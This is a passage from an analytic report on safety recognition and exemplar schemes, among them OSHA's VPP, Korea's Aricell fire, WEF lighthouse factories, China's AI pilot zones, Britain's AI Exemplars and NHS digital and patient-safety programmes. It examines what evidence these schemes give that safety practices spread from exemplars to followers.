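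The same arithmetic also weakens the entry test. A plant of that size that is no safer than average has a 57 per cent chance of finishing three years with a rate below the average, and OSHA's more lenient method for small sites makes passing even easier. OSHA's teams do look at much more than injuries, but the assessment then depends mostly on their visits, and the auditors had shown that some of those were late.

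### Why low injury rates do not show that the programme works

OSHA still compares VPP sites' injury rates with their industries' averages. In its *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates*, the 1,006 participating sites outside construction had total injury rates 53 per cent below average and rates of serious cases 59 per cent below. OSHA estimates that these sites avoided 3,605 injuries compared with what would be expected in their industries. In a 2026 statement about its cooperative approach, OSHA named VPP as one of its successes and said "we know this approach works".

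The estimate of avoided injuries assumes that the sites would have had average rates if they had never joined. But OSHA requires low rates for entry and can remove members whose rates stay high, so members would have lower rates than the industry even if membership had no effect. In the example above, the average plants that pass the test by luck would have about 26 per cent fewer cases than the industry over the qualifying years, despite being no safer.

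Luck of that kind fades after a site joins, so it cannot explain a 53 per cent gap that lasts for years. Many VPP sites are probably safer than their competitors, though some may report fewer of their injuries. But the safer sites may have been safer before they applied. In OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2021 Injury and Illness Rates*, which covered 1,232 sites, the gap in total cases was also 53 per cent. Membership fell by 18 per cent in three years while the gap stayed the same. Either a programme that lowers injuries or one that only admits sites that are already safe could produce this pattern.

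OSHA could have used its own waiting list as a comparison group. The inspector general found that applications in one region waited an average of 687 days before OSHA began to process them. Because the sites in that queue had also chosen to apply, comparing them with admitted sites would remove much of the positive selection. But a site has to run its safety system for a year before approval, so much of the benefit, perhaps most of it, may come while it prepares for the badge. An evaluator would therefore have to start counting injuries before that preparation began.

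### The Aricell fire

In June 2024 a fire at the Aricell battery factory in Hwaseong, South Korea, killed 23 people. The Korea Occupational Safety and Health Agency (KOSHA) had named the factory an excellent workplace three years in a row for managing its risks. Under the agency's scheme, companies assess the hazards in their own workplaces, and those that do it well receive lower premiums for industrial accident insurance and relief from inspection.

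After the fire, the labour ministry inspected the site for two weeks. It identified 65 violations for legal action and 82 that called for fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Preventing a 'Second Arisel Fire'... Mandatory Safety Training and Strengthened Risk Assessment*, which spells the company's name differently. Emergency doors in two places faced the wrong way for escape. Two areas with flammable vapour lacked gas detectors and alarms, and the company had not marked out an explosion-risk zone. It had also neglected safety training and health checks.

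Inspectors who know that 23 people have died look harder than usual, and a special inspection would probably find violations at many small factories. But an evaluator could have seen much of what was wrong at Aricell, such as a door that opened the wrong way, by walking through the building, without thousands of site-years of data. An assessment can record that a company has a procedure for identifying hazards without anyone checking whether the hazards are still there, which is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

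The ministry acknowledged that inspectors had passed over the plant even though it was high-risk. Recognition may not have been the only reason. The government promised to prioritize 200 workplaces with a high risk of fire or explosion that nobody had inspected in the previous three years, so inspectors seem to have missed workplaces outside the recognition scheme too.

In August 2024 the government announced that it would raise the standard for recognition. It would also reclaim a company's insurance discount if a major accident happened within three years of recognition, so that companies could not use the scheme just to cut their premiums. It promised expert advice and a return visit within six months to workplaces that rated themselves poorly in a separate self-assessment. The package also included compulsory safety training for all foreign workers, which the ministry said would require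 amending the Industrial Safety and Health Act.

Reclaiming discounts is fair, since the public should not reward a company for safety after a disaster, but it is a weak incentive. A safety routine that halves a 1 per cent yearly risk of a major accident cuts the chance of losing the discount over three years from about 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If the discount is worth $10,000, the routine saves the company about $150 on average through this rule. A company that ignores a 1 per cent risk of killing its workers is unlikely to adopt the routine for $150. The tougher entry standard matters more because it applies to every recognised company, not only those that have had a disaster.

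The ministry also planned to write safety guidelines for the battery industry based on the fire and on companies that had taken proper precautions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Inspection of 'Arisel Factory' with 23 Deaths*. In effect, it planned to respond to one exemplar's failure by finding better ones. That could work if officials choose the new exemplars through inspections.

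### What would make a badge informative

The value of a badge depends on how often unsafe sites receive it. Suppose that half of a scheme's applicants are safe and that 80 per cent of these win the badge. If 60 per cent of the unsafe applicants also win it, the badge should raise a visitor's confidence that a site is safe from 50 per cent to only 57 per cent. If better checks cut the share of unsafe applicants who win to 10 per cent, that confidence rises to 89 per cent. The same problem affects voluntary environmental clubs, whose members promise to pollute less.

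The most direct improvement is to have outsiders check the injury data, because a company that keeps its inspection relief by reporting low numbers has a reason to underreport injuries. Outsiders can compare the company's injury log with medical records or insurance claims. OSHA's teams were supposed to do this, but GAO found that most lacked the necessary approval. Evaluators from other member companies bring useful expertise, but they have an interest in the scheme's reputation and may later be evaluated by the people they are judging.

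Surprise visits would help find problems that a company can hide for a day. An announced visit can find a badly installed door or a missing alarm, but it is less likely to reveal that operators normally bypass the alarm or that supervisors skip the weekly inspection. A random sample of sites would be enough. If OSHA made unannounced visits to 100 of its roughly 1,000 sites, chosen at random, and 13 per cent failed, it would know the failure rate for the whole programme to within about seven percentage points. It could then publish that rate, which would be better evidence than self-reported injuries.

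It should also be possible to take a badge away, but the grounds for doing so affect what companies report. If a few minor injuries are enough for expulsion, managers will discourage workers from recording them. Deaths are harder to hide, and inspectors can establish serious violations and falsified records independently, so these are better grounds for removal. OSHA's current manual lists all three as possible grounds, along with high injury rates. The regional head has discretion in most cases, which keeps good companies from being removed over bad luck but can also keep bad ones in the program.

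OSHA's two newest awards have opposite effects on oversight. VPP Elite is for sites that have held a Star for at least 15 years and have gone five years without a work-related death or a serious violation, with injury rates below the industry average in each of those five years. Elite sites send in fuller self-evaluations, but OSHA visits them only every seven or eight years. A record that long is good evidence if the figures are accurate, but less frequent visits give OSHA fewer chances to check them. VPP Emeritus is for sites with at least 25 years as a Star. They leave the programme with a letter of commendation and go back on the list for programmed inspections. A recognition scheme could work that way from the start, praising a factory for its record without exempting it from inspection.

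## What lighthouse factories, AI pilot zones and government AI exemplars spread

OSHA asks sites about safety before it gives them a flag, but many newer exemplar schemes are meant to speed up deployment, and their organisers select for output, speed or technical sophistication. Three examples are the World Economic Forum's lighthouse factories, China's pilot zones for AI and the British government's AI exemplars. This section looks at what the organisers of each scheme select for and measure, what has spread to followers, and whether any of the measures concerns safety.

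### Lighthouse factories

The World Economic Forum started the Global Lighthouse Network with the consultancy McKinsey in 2018. More than 70 per cent of factories were then struggling to take digital technology beyond isolated pilots, according to the forum's *Smart, sustainable manufacturing* (2025). The network gives awards to sites that have moved beyond pilots. It aims to help leaders share their lessons so that everyone else can advance, according to its website, *Global Lighthouse Network*. In January 2026 the network had 223 sites, 101 of them in China. By June it had 238, according to the forum's *New Global Lighthouse Sites Demonstrate How AI Is Rewiring Manufacturing* (2026).

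Each site applies for one of five awards. The productivity award is for cost and quality, the supply chain resilience award for service and agility, and the customer centricity award for bringing tailored products to market quickly. The sustainability award is for cutting energy and water use, emissions and waste. The talent award is for improving the workforce through better "work design and safety", recruitment, training and effectiveness. Worker safety appears only in the talent award, which dates from 2025 (World Economic Forum, *Global Lighthouse Network*, 2026). None of the definitions mentions the safety of AI systems, such as how a site tests software before letting it control a furnace.

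The panel may look at accidents anyway, since the Forum says that every lighthouse performs strongly on all five dimensions. But few of the results the Forum publicises concern safety. Its June 2026 announcement describes 15 new winners, only one of which, a nuclear power station at Fuding in Fujian province, reports a result related to safety. The station says it reduced human error by 71 per cent and raised profit per employee by 50 per cent. Human error is a sensible accident precursor to count at a nuclear plant, but the figure depends on whether staff report their mistakes. The other 14 winners report results such as shorter lead times, fewer defects and lower emissions.

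In September 2025 the World Economic Forum reported average gains of more than 50 per cent in productivity and 80 per cent in defect reduction. McKinsey's *The continuing evolution of the Global Lighthouse Network* gives a 40 per cent average gain in labour productivity and a 48 per cent cut in lead times. The Forum's *5 takeaways from the world's largest dataset on industrial transformation* (2025) also gives an average productivity gain of around 40 per cent, but the median gain was 18 per cent at sites with standardised routines for quality, maintenance and workforce training, and 9 per cent at less mature sites. If those two groups cover all the sites, the overall median lies between 9 and 18 per cent. The Forum explains that a leading group pulls up the average. A follower should expect a gain nearer the median, at best.

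Even the median covers only the winners. Suppose 1,000 factories try a new technology and their productivity gains follow a bell curve, averaging 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the best 50 apply and win awards, their average gain will be about 41 per cent. Even if all 50 figures are accurate, a factory that copies the technology should expect a gain of 10 per cent. This is the kind of positive selection that Wang and Yang found in China's policy trials, except that here the organisers select directly on the result.

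The Forum's dataset covers 1,085 projects that lighthouses and the Forum's partners submitted between 2017 and 2025. For some projects the Forum has before-and-after figures, and for others only an impact the company declared. It has no comparison group of ordinary factories. The Forum nevertheless draws lessons from correlations within the data, such as one of 0.146 between productivity and sustainability gains, which means one accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. The strongest correlation it highlights as a driver is 0.43, between talent and productivity. It reports that 75 per cent of sites that worked on talent had above-median performance, but "talent" includes safety, skills and worker experience, so it is unclear whether safety contributed.

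One example in the dataset touches on safety. At a car parts supplier, operators helped design the dashboards that display their daily figures. Within three months, absenteeism fell by 30 per cent, throughput rose by 12 per cent and "safety observations" doubled. If these are hazards that workers noticed and reported, the increase is probably good news, like a rise in near-miss reports under a new reporting routine. Of all the Forum's examples, this one comes closest to a risk management practice that another factory could copy.

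A factory outside the network would have trouble copying a lighthouse factory. According to the World Economic Forum's *About the Global Lighthouse Network*, the public can watch a live-streamed event, but only the Forum's manufacturing partners and network members can visit lighthouses, and only members can attend monthly sessions on putting the technology to work. Leaders therefore learn mostly from each other, and the small manufacturers that most need the know-how are the least likely to get access. The advisory board includes Schneider Electric, which won two of the 15 awards described in June 2026. Schneider may well deserve them, and McKinsey stresses that an independent panel of experts chooses the winners.

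Some local governments also offer incentives to companies that earn the lighthouse title, and some regions have committed to developing several lighthouses. In the adoption rule, these policies raise s for becoming a lighthouse but not for copying one without seeking the title. They may explain part of the network's growth, though competition for the title could raise standards among unsuccessful applicants.

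The closest thing to independent evidence on followers is Chen and Guo (2023), *数字化转型、工资增长与企业间收入差距*, a Chinese study of digital technology and pay at 2,846 listed companies from 2010 to 2020. It compared industries that had a lighthouse factory with industries that did not. In industries with one, wages rose more as the industry went digital, and the productivity gap between firms was narrower because the weakest firms had improved. Other firms in those industries also lost some highly skilled staff and capital, which Chen and Guo attribute to the leaders drawing them away.

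This fits the idea that lighthouses help followers, but it is weak evidence. The network existed for only the last three of the 11 years. Lighthouses also tend to appear in industries that are already modernising, where laggards might have caught up anyway. The study measures digital transformation by counting digital terms in annual reports, which a firm can increase without changing its factory. It does not measure safety, and the loss of skilled staff is, if anything, a bad sign for safety, because a follower would need those people to run a safety routine.

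Official green factory certification, a different Chinese scheme, seems to have reached other firms more directly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *绿色工厂认证与企业供应链绿色协同*, studied listed manufacturers from 2009 to 2023 and found that after a firm won certification, the environmental performance of its suppliers and customers improved. The effect came partly from technology passing between the firms and partly from the certified firm's greater bargaining power, and it was stronger where the partners depended heavily on the supply chain. A supplier copies a customer's standard because it wants to keep the contract. Lighthouses could use the same pressure, since many belong to very large companies. If they made incident reporting a condition of supply, they could probably spread it further than they could through site visits.

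### China's two sets of AI pilot zones

Two Chinese ministries have named AI pilot zones since 2019. One of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, runs the "innovation and development" zones and had approved 18 by the end of 2021. *Technological Transformation of Environmental Governance* lists Beijing as the first, in February 2019, and Shanghai as the second, in May. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* (2026), the ministry chose places mainly for their industry, digital infrastructure and capacity to innovate, while trying to include some less advanced regions. The zones are supposed to produce models that the rest of the country can replicate.

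The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the "innovative application" zones, which focus on using AI in the economy. It approved the first in May 2019, according to *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance*. Shanghai came first, followed by Jinan, Qingdao and Shenzhen, then Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu, and later Nanjing, Changsha and Wuhan. Several of these cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, hold both titles, so researchers studying one set of zones may attribute the other's effects to it.

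Researchers have evaluated both sets with a staggered difference-in-differences design. It extends the calculation with two regions in the report's first section to many cities that join in different years. The basic equation is

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β·Z(i,t) + controls + error

where Y is the outcome in city i in year t. The term a(i) captures whatever is permanently different about a city, and b(t) captures whatever happens to every city in a given year. Z is 1 once the city is a zone and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is the average change that follows from becoming a zone, provided that the parallel-trends assumption holds. Researchers check it by testing whether the two groups were already diverging before the zones began.

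Cities became AI pilot zones in different years, which can bias estimates of the policy's effect. Suppose becoming a zone adds two points to a city's score every year, and City A joins in 2019 and City B in 2021. In 2021 both cities gain two points, so comparing B with A suggests that the policy did nothing for B. A simple regression mixes such comparisons with sound ones against cities that never became zones. The better studies measure how much the flawed comparisons matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability*, comparisons that use earlier zones as the benchmark carry only 3.5 per cent of the weight, and two newer methods that avoid the problem still give positive effects.

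Those checks can't rule out that something else happened to the chosen cities at the same time. Most zones began between 2019 and 2021, overlapping with the start of the pandemic, and cities with strong digital industries may have fared differently in it whether or not a ministry had designated them. The design also uses the intended followers as the comparison group, so any spillover to them shrinks β, and a large β could even mean that nothing had spread.

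### What the zone studies measure

Peng and Cai (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, compared 283 cities from 2010 to 2023 and found that becoming an innovation and development zone raised a composite index of urban resilience by 0.038. All four components rose, by between 0.030 (economic resilience) and 0.048 (infrastructure). The index can rise without any fall in accidents, so this is not direct evidence that the zones improved safety. The effects were larger in cities that already had good digital infrastructure, which suggests that cities that follow with worse infrastructure may benefit less.

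*Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* finds a similar pattern at the level of firms. It covers Chinese listed companies from 2014 to 2024 and uses a sustainability score that is high only when a firm does well on both profit and a commercial rating of its social responsibility. Firms in the zones gained 0.0196, about 4.5 per cent of the average score. The effect was 0.0244 among firms with many research staff and statistically indistinguishable from zero among the rest. If firms inside a zone need research staff to benefit, similar firms hundreds of kilometres away probably need them too. The score is also flawed, because a firm can often raise it by earning more without treating anyone better.

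The least believable result concerns innovation. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* covers 283 cities from 2012 to 2023, but only nine of them, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, were application zones. Of the 3,396 observations, 32 are of zones in operation. With controls, the estimated effect on the innovation index is 2.189 standardised units. If these are standard deviations, as they usually are, the effect is more than 360 points on an index that averages 38.

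Compound growth could produce much of this. If one city scores 1,000 and another 20, and both grow by 20 per cent, the first gains 200 points and the second gains four, so the gap widens by 196 points without any policy. The paper reports no significant divergence before the zones began, which counts in its favour. Yet the index grew more slowly in all nine cities in 2023 than in any year from 2013 to 2017, which is hard to reconcile with an enormous boost. The paper attributes the slowdown to the pandemic. Its more modest finding, that the number of AI firms and the density of robots rose in the zones, is easier to believe, and it is evidence of deployment.

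*The Carbon Reduction Effect of AI Policy* uses data on 282 cities from 2010 to 2023 and reports that carbon emissions fell by 6.3 per cent in the AI pilot zones and by 8.6 per cent in neighbouring cities. A spillover larger than the direct effect is suspicious. It is more likely that the zones and their neighbours share something else, such as being in prosperous regions where heavy industry is shrinking. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Research on the Supply Chain Spillover Effect of Artificial Intelligence*, examine a more plausible route, from firms in the zones to their suppliers, but the outcome they study is digital innovation.

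Other studies measure outcomes further from safety than their titles suggest. *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* (2025) found that firms in the zones became 1.7 per cent more efficient at green research and 1.4 per cent more efficient at turning it into results. It infers the health benefits from lower pollution rather than measuring health. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* studies a risk to shareholders. Hao and Rui (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation*, looked at whether firms file low-value green patents. Zhai and Huang (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence affect the environmental performance of enterprises?*, studied environmental performance, and Chen, Chen and Gong, in *人工智能如何驱动劳动力再配置？*, followed workers moving between industries.

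| Study | Sample | Outcome | Reported effect of the zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Cai | 283 cities, 2010–2023 | Urban resilience index | Up 0.038 |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* | Listed firms, 2014–2024 | Score combining profit and social responsibility | Up 0.0196 |
| *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* | 283 cities, 2012–2023 | Innovation index | Up 2.189 standardised units (doubtful) |
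| *The Carbon Reduction Effect of AI Policy* | 282 cities, 2010–2023 | Carbon emissions | Down 6.3% in zones, 8.6% next door (doubtful) |
| *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* | Firms, 2011–2022 | Efficiency of green research and of its output | Up 1.7% and 1.4% |
| Hao and Rui | Listed firms, 2011–2023 | Low-value green patenting | Down |
| Zhai and Huang | Listed firms, 2009–2022 | Environmental performance | Up |
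| Chen, Chen and Gong | Household survey, 2016–2022 | Movement of workers between industries | From services to manufacturing |
| *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* | Firms | Risk of a share price crash | Down |

None of these outcomes measures accidents, incidents or risk management practices. Emissions are a harm, but the environmental results don't show whether firms test AI systems before using them or record what goes wrong. Part of the reason is that listed companies publish accounts and cities publish yearbooks, but nobody publishes a yearly count of AI failures by city. The ministries could have collected one by making incident reports a condition of the title.

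The closest study with an accident outcome concerns two older programmes, for "innovative cities" and "smart cities". *Does one plus one exceed two?* (Li, Han and Xu, 2025) compared 218 cities from 2008 to 2023 and found that cities in both programmes had on average 69.8 fewer deaths in workplace accidents than cities in neither. Deaths at work fell across China over this period. If they fell by the same proportion everywhere, larger cities would show larger falls in numbers, and programmes that favoured larger cities would seem to have saved lives even if they had no effect.

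The study also reports that the two programmes improved safety in cities up to 800 kilometres away, worsened it in cities 800 to 1,400 kilometres away, and had no effect beyond that. The worsening might come from dangerous factories moving to those cities, since copying safety practices would not make them more dangerous. The study suggests that the programmes work partly by pushing local governments to renovate, relocate or close risky industries. Relocation lowers a pilot city's death count by raising another city's, so a national total would be a better test than a comparison between cities.

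### Whether safer machines are enough

Supporters of deployment schemes can argue that the schemes don't need to spread safety routines, because modern machines are safer than the ones they replace. There is good evidence for this from China, where the stock of industrial robots grew from about 127,000 in 2013 to 757,000 in 2019. Over the same years, serious workplace accidents fell from 0.218 to 0.040 per thousand people, and deaths fell from 0.0446 to 0.0218.

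*Robots as Guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares cities to estimate how much robots contributed to the fall in accidents and deaths, since the trends alone prove little. It counts a city as more exposed to robots if many of its people initially worked in industries that later bought a lot of them, such as cars and electronics. This measure doesn't rely on a city's own robot purchases, which might depend on how safe its factories already were. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with about 0.25 fewer accidents and 0.035 fewer deaths per thousand people. The paper estimates that robots account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in accidents and more than 70 per cent of the fall in deaths.

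Chinese officials have reasons to hide accidents, so the researchers checked the official figures against a household survey that asks about injuries and work-related illness, and against the number of internet searches about injury certification and compensation. Both also indicated that safety had improved. In the survey, the gains went mainly to older workers, less educated workers and people in physically demanding factory jobs. Nearly all of the improvement came from existing jobs becoming safer, and very little from workers moving to safer jobs or losing their jobs.

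Yu and Gao's *机器人应用、职业伤害减少与生命健康收益* (2024) used a different set of accident records and also found that robots significantly reduced accidents and deaths. It relies on the same international data on robots, so the two studies are not fully independent. Both findings also rest on the assumption that car and electronics factories did not become safer for some other reason, such as stricter audits by foreign customers. Even so, the evidence that robots prevented many injuries is strong, and stronger than the evidence that any badge in this field had an effect.

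An exemplar scheme could therefore save lives purely by speeding up the purchase of robots. The application zones, where robot density rose, may have done this, although nobody seems to have estimated how many injuries they prevented. But Yu and Gao found the effect clearer in places with sound medical and work-injury protection, which suggests that robots do more good where institutions already protect workers.

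The benefit also depends on what the machine does. A welding robot takes over a task that used to injure people, while software that reads scans or drafts reports removes no such physical hazard and can introduce new errors. Luo and colleagues' main figures end in 2019, before companies adopted today's AI systems. A factory that uses such a system to schedule maintenance may prevent breakdowns, or it may skip an inspection that an experienced engineer would have insisted on, and data on industrial robots cannot show which will happen more often.

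### Driving zones and compulsory reports

Chinese officials have had to ask more of driverless cars, because their failures can kill passers-by. Beijing issued rules for road tests in December 2017, Shanghai followed in March 2018, and three ministries issued national rules a month later. Beijing opened a large demonstration zone for automated driving in 2020, and the ministries revised the national rules in 2021.

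Under the 2021 rules, a company has to test a vehicle on a closed site before taking it onto public roads. The vehicle must store data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash. If a crash kills or seriously injures someone, the company must tell the local authorities within 24 hours and later send them an analysis of the cause. Any company that wants to test on public roads has to adopt these risk management practices.

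Some of this has since moved from test vehicles to ordinary products. A mandatory national standard that took effect in January 2026 requires vehicles with automated driving systems to carry a data recorder. The zones weren't the only influence, since a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping had already required recorders. Still, the move from city rule to national rule to product standard shows how a practice can spread without companies choosing to copy an exemplar they admire. This process is weaker at helping companies learn from each other. Crash analyses go to officials, so a rival benefits only if officials pass on the lesson or change a rule because of it.

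### Britain's AI Exemplars

The British government has been more open about the limits of its programme. In August 2025 it set out a portfolio of projects called the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, in which departments would try AI in public services and learn quickly from the results. Ten months later, the Government Digital Service, which helps departments with technology, reviewed the scheme in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026).

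The pilots mostly worked. AI tools in the probation service had summarised more than 150,000 meetings, and a fund for diagnostic AI in the National Health Service (NHS) had supported millions of scans and helped to shorten the wait for results. The review includes these measures of use and speed but no error rates or incident counts, although both would be easy to collect. The probation service, for example, could have staff check a random sample of 500 summaries against recordings or notes. If 10 contained a serious mistake, the rate would be about 2 per cent, with a margin of error of a little over one percentage point, and roughly 3,000 of the 150,000 summaries would contain such a mistake.

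Moving beyond the pilots was slow and took a lot of staff time. Departments struggled to show early value, buy the products under government procurement rules and prepare their data, and several were doing similar work in parallel. This is a little surprising, because practices spread well between plants with the same owner in the Indian weaving experiment, and departments all belong to one government. But they have separate budgets, contracts and data, so they may be closer to separate firms. Meetings between project teams helped them compare approaches and spot common problems.

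Central help was most useful where departments had the same need. GDS lists evaluation, "AI assurance and safety", legal and commercial questions, and planning for adoption. Assurance means checking that a system is reliable and safe enough for its purpose. If 30 projects each spent £200,000 on safety tests, the total would be £6 million. If a central team instead built a shared set of tests for £1 million and each project spent £50,000 adapting them, the total would fall to £2.5 million. In the adoption rule, each department's cost c would drop by three-quarters, making it much easier for a department to accept a routine that saves it nothing.

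Shared tests don't replace local ones, because a tool that works on one hospital's scanners may fail on another's. Each site still needs to check the tool before use and watch for errors afterwards. A central team can reduce the work by supplying the method and test cases, but it cannot monitor the tool for each site.

The review comes from the body that supported the programme, and it has no comparison group, so its positive findings deserve some caution. Its finding that scaling was slow is more credible because it doesn't make the sponsor look good. The government has decided to concentrate on fewer, larger programmes, including a national AI tutoring service for schools and a wider rollout of diagnostic tools. This should reduce duplicated effort and let a few good teams test thoroughly, but a fault that would have affected one pilot could now reach every school that uses the tutoring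 service.

Large programmes also rely less on one department copying another. The NHS's earlier digital exemplars instead paired leading hospitals with followers, so their record is a better test of whether know-how can spread when someone organises the sharing.

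## How model hospitals passed their methods to others

The NHS's Global Digital Exemplars scheme grew out of a 2016 review by the American physician Robert Wachter, who concluded that the health service could not afford to update every hospital's computing at once. He recommended paying a group of advanced hospitals to modernise first and then teach the others. According to *Interorganizational Knowledge Sharing to Establish Digital Health Learning Ecosystems*, the scheme was the first national programme of digital change designed to make health organisations share knowledge in a concerted way.

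Earlier approaches to computerising NHS hospitals had disappointed. From 2002, the NHS bought electronic record systems centrally, and the early ones often failed to meet the needs of hospitals and their staff. From 2011 to 2016, it left hospitals to computerise without central direction, but many lacked the money and capacity. *Beginning a joint digitally enabled transformation and learning journey* (Williams and Cresswell, 2021) gives this history. It is the final report of an independent evaluation that NHS England paid for.

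### Exemplars, followers and blueprints

NHS England began choosing providers in December 2016 and eventually took in 51: 33 that ran acute hospitals, 15 mental health providers and three ambulance services. Apart from the ambulance services, 23 were exemplars and 25 were "fast followers", somewhat less advanced organisations that each worked with an exemplar. Each acute exemplar received £10 million and each acute follower £5 million, which they had to match from their own budgets. Central spending was £302 million, about 6 per cent of the NHS's budget for digital change over the period. NHS England released the money as providers carried out their plans. It expected exemplars to reach level 6, and followers level 5, on an international scale for hospitals' use of electronic records, with a lower target for mental health exemplars.

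Besides the partnerships, the scheme had two formal ways of sharing know-how. One was the blueprint, a document in which a hospital described a system's technology and how it had introduced it. A blueprint for electronic prescribing, for example, might list the equipment, the training and the order in which wards switched over. NHS England hoped that blueprints would let other hospitals skip some of the stages the exemplars had gone through. The other was a set of learning networks, some of them centrally funded, in which staff from different hospitals compared their experience.

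Informal contact greatly strengthened these arrangements. Staff emailed each other, visited each other's sites, held teleconferences and went on secondment. One member of a follower's programme team told the evaluators that little was formal any more, and that colleagues would telephone the exemplar to ask how it did something. The writers of a blueprint have to guess what readers will get stuck on. A nurse on a visit can ask about details they may not have thought to include, such as why the exemplar gave up on its first version of a screen.

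The evaluators found that exchange worked best between hospitals that used the same software, were near each other, shared clinical services or had similar cultures. Hospitals can get some of these advantages by choosing partners carefully. But the evaluators also warned that if every hospital in a region buys the same system so that staff can help each other, the supplier gains a local monopoly.

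### What changed in the exemplars and their followers

The evaluation covered 36 of the 51 providers, leaving out the ambulance services, nine followers that joined late and three providers that merged with others. *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, a later comparison of three such evaluations, gives the number of interviews as 628.

Williams and Cresswell concluded that the programme had largely met its aims. Most providers were on track to meet their targets, usually through major upgrades to their electronic records. Those that already had a long-term plan moved faster, and the others acquired one. The programme's prestige helped, because staff were proud of having won a place and hospitals had more influence over their suppliers. A clinical leader at one follower said that it had done in one year what its exemplar had taken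 five years to develop. Some of that time would probably have been saved without the partnership, because later buyers usually get a more mature product, but a fivefold difference suggests that the partnership helped.

The evidence on safety is much thinner. One follower reported 16 fewer cardiac arrests in the four months after it finished installing advanced patient monitoring, and a fall in the death rate among intensive care patients from 64 to 54 per cent. If there were 100 such patients in each period, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The programme's main measure does not show whether safety improved either, because it scored what a hospital's technology could do, which did not always match local priorities or patients' results. Hospitals also had to gather figures on the benefits of each project, which was a lot of work for staff who gained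 nothing from the figures.

The evaluators argued that traditional before-and-after evaluation suits such programmes badly, because record systems take years to produce benefits and many other things change in the meantime. That is a fair point about cost savings and health outcomes, but without comparison hospitals, nobody can tell how much the participants would have achieved with their own money and the rest of the £4.7 billion. The evaluators were also close to the programme. They shared findings with its managers during the evaluation, one of them had helped to select the exemplars, and another worked for an exemplar. They declared these links, and their account of how staff shared know-how seems trustworthy, but their overall verdict deserves more caution.

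The largest gap was in reaching hospitals outside the scheme. Wachter had proposed exemplars as a way to reach the whole NHS, but the money and personal contact went to 51 providers, and even the followers were fairly advanced. The evaluators thought some lessons would not transfer easily to hospitals with weaker technology. In December 2019 the government announced the Digital Aspirants programme, which gave much smaller sums to a wider range of providers. The evaluators asked the NHS to use staff from the exemplars and followers as advisers to other hospitals, and warned that their experience could otherwise disperse. They also noted that programmes of three years or less are too short for a change that takes five to ten.

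### The Safer Patients Initiative

The Health Foundation, an independent British charity, had already tried a similar approach aimed at safety itself. Its Safer Patients Initiative set out to halve the number of adverse events (harm that patients suffer from their care), first in four hospitals and then in others. The foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative phase one* (2011) describes the design and results of the first phase.

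The four hospitals won their places in a competition. The judges, who visited a shortlist of eight, looked for committed leaders, openness and a willingness to be an exemplar for others. They did not assess how much safety work each hospital was already doing. Each winner received £775,000, which paid for staff to make the changes and for the services of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit. The 18-month programme began in January 2005.

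Some methods were general: senior managers toured the wards to discuss safety, and staff learned to test small changes and measure the results. Others addressed particular dangers: nurses recorded patients' vital signs on charts that showed when someone was getting worse, staff used a standard format to pass on information, and posters reminded everyone to clean their hands. Teams of 15 to 20 people from each hospital attended four learning sessions and then had to spread the methods to their colleagues. The hospitals also kept in touch through site visits and conference calls.

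Researchers led by the University of Birmingham compared the four hospitals with 18 others, before and after the programme. Their main source was the case notes of patients over 65 with acute respiratory disease, who often deteriorate suddenly. Reviewers checked whether staff had measured vital signs on time, responded properly to bad readings and prescribed the right drugs. The planned sample of about 1,300 sets of notes would have given the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 50 to 65 per cent. The researchers also surveyed staff and patients, counted deaths, and spent about 300 hours observing wards in the four hospitals.

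Care of acutely ill patients, including the recording of vital signs, improved markedly, but it also improved in the comparison hospitals. According to the report's foreword, monitoring improved somewhat more in the participating hospitals, but the summary attributes none of the improvement to the programme. Errors and adverse events did not fall among the patients studied.

The observers' account of the wards may explain why. The exemplar's senior managers understood the programme and were enthusiastic about it, but the ward staff who would have to use its methods tended to know little about it or to regard it as an instruction from above. Some saw the people who had taken part as an elite. Having the same owner, which helped in the Indian weaving experiment, was apparently not enough here.

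Supporters could fairly say that the test was too demanding, because the programme could have been worth its cost without having a detectable effect on deaths. The grant was between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent of what a participating hospital spent over 18 months, and little of it reached the wards. At the price the NHS normally pays for a year of healthy life, saving fewer than seven lives per hospital would have justified the cost. No evaluator could have detected that, because in a hospital with 600 deaths a year, the total varies by about 24 from year to year by chance. But the programme had promised to halve adverse events, and a change that large would have been hard to miss.

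### Nine hospitals against nine

The second phase allowed a cleaner comparison. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) compared nine participating hospitals with nine matched ones. Each match was a general hospital trust with a similar management structure, legal status, size, and urban or rural setting. The programme ran from March 2007 to September 2008, with a smaller budget per hospital than in the first phase.

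Both groups improved on many measures. Staff became much more likely to record patients' breathing rates within six and twelve hours of admission. Use of soap and alcohol hand rub rose sharply, and infections with *Clostridium difficile* and MRSA, two bacteria that spread in hospitals, fell. None of these changes differed significantly between the groups. A few measures had little room for improvement. Surgical teams, for example, were already giving preventive antibiotics in more than 94 per cent of cases before the programme began.

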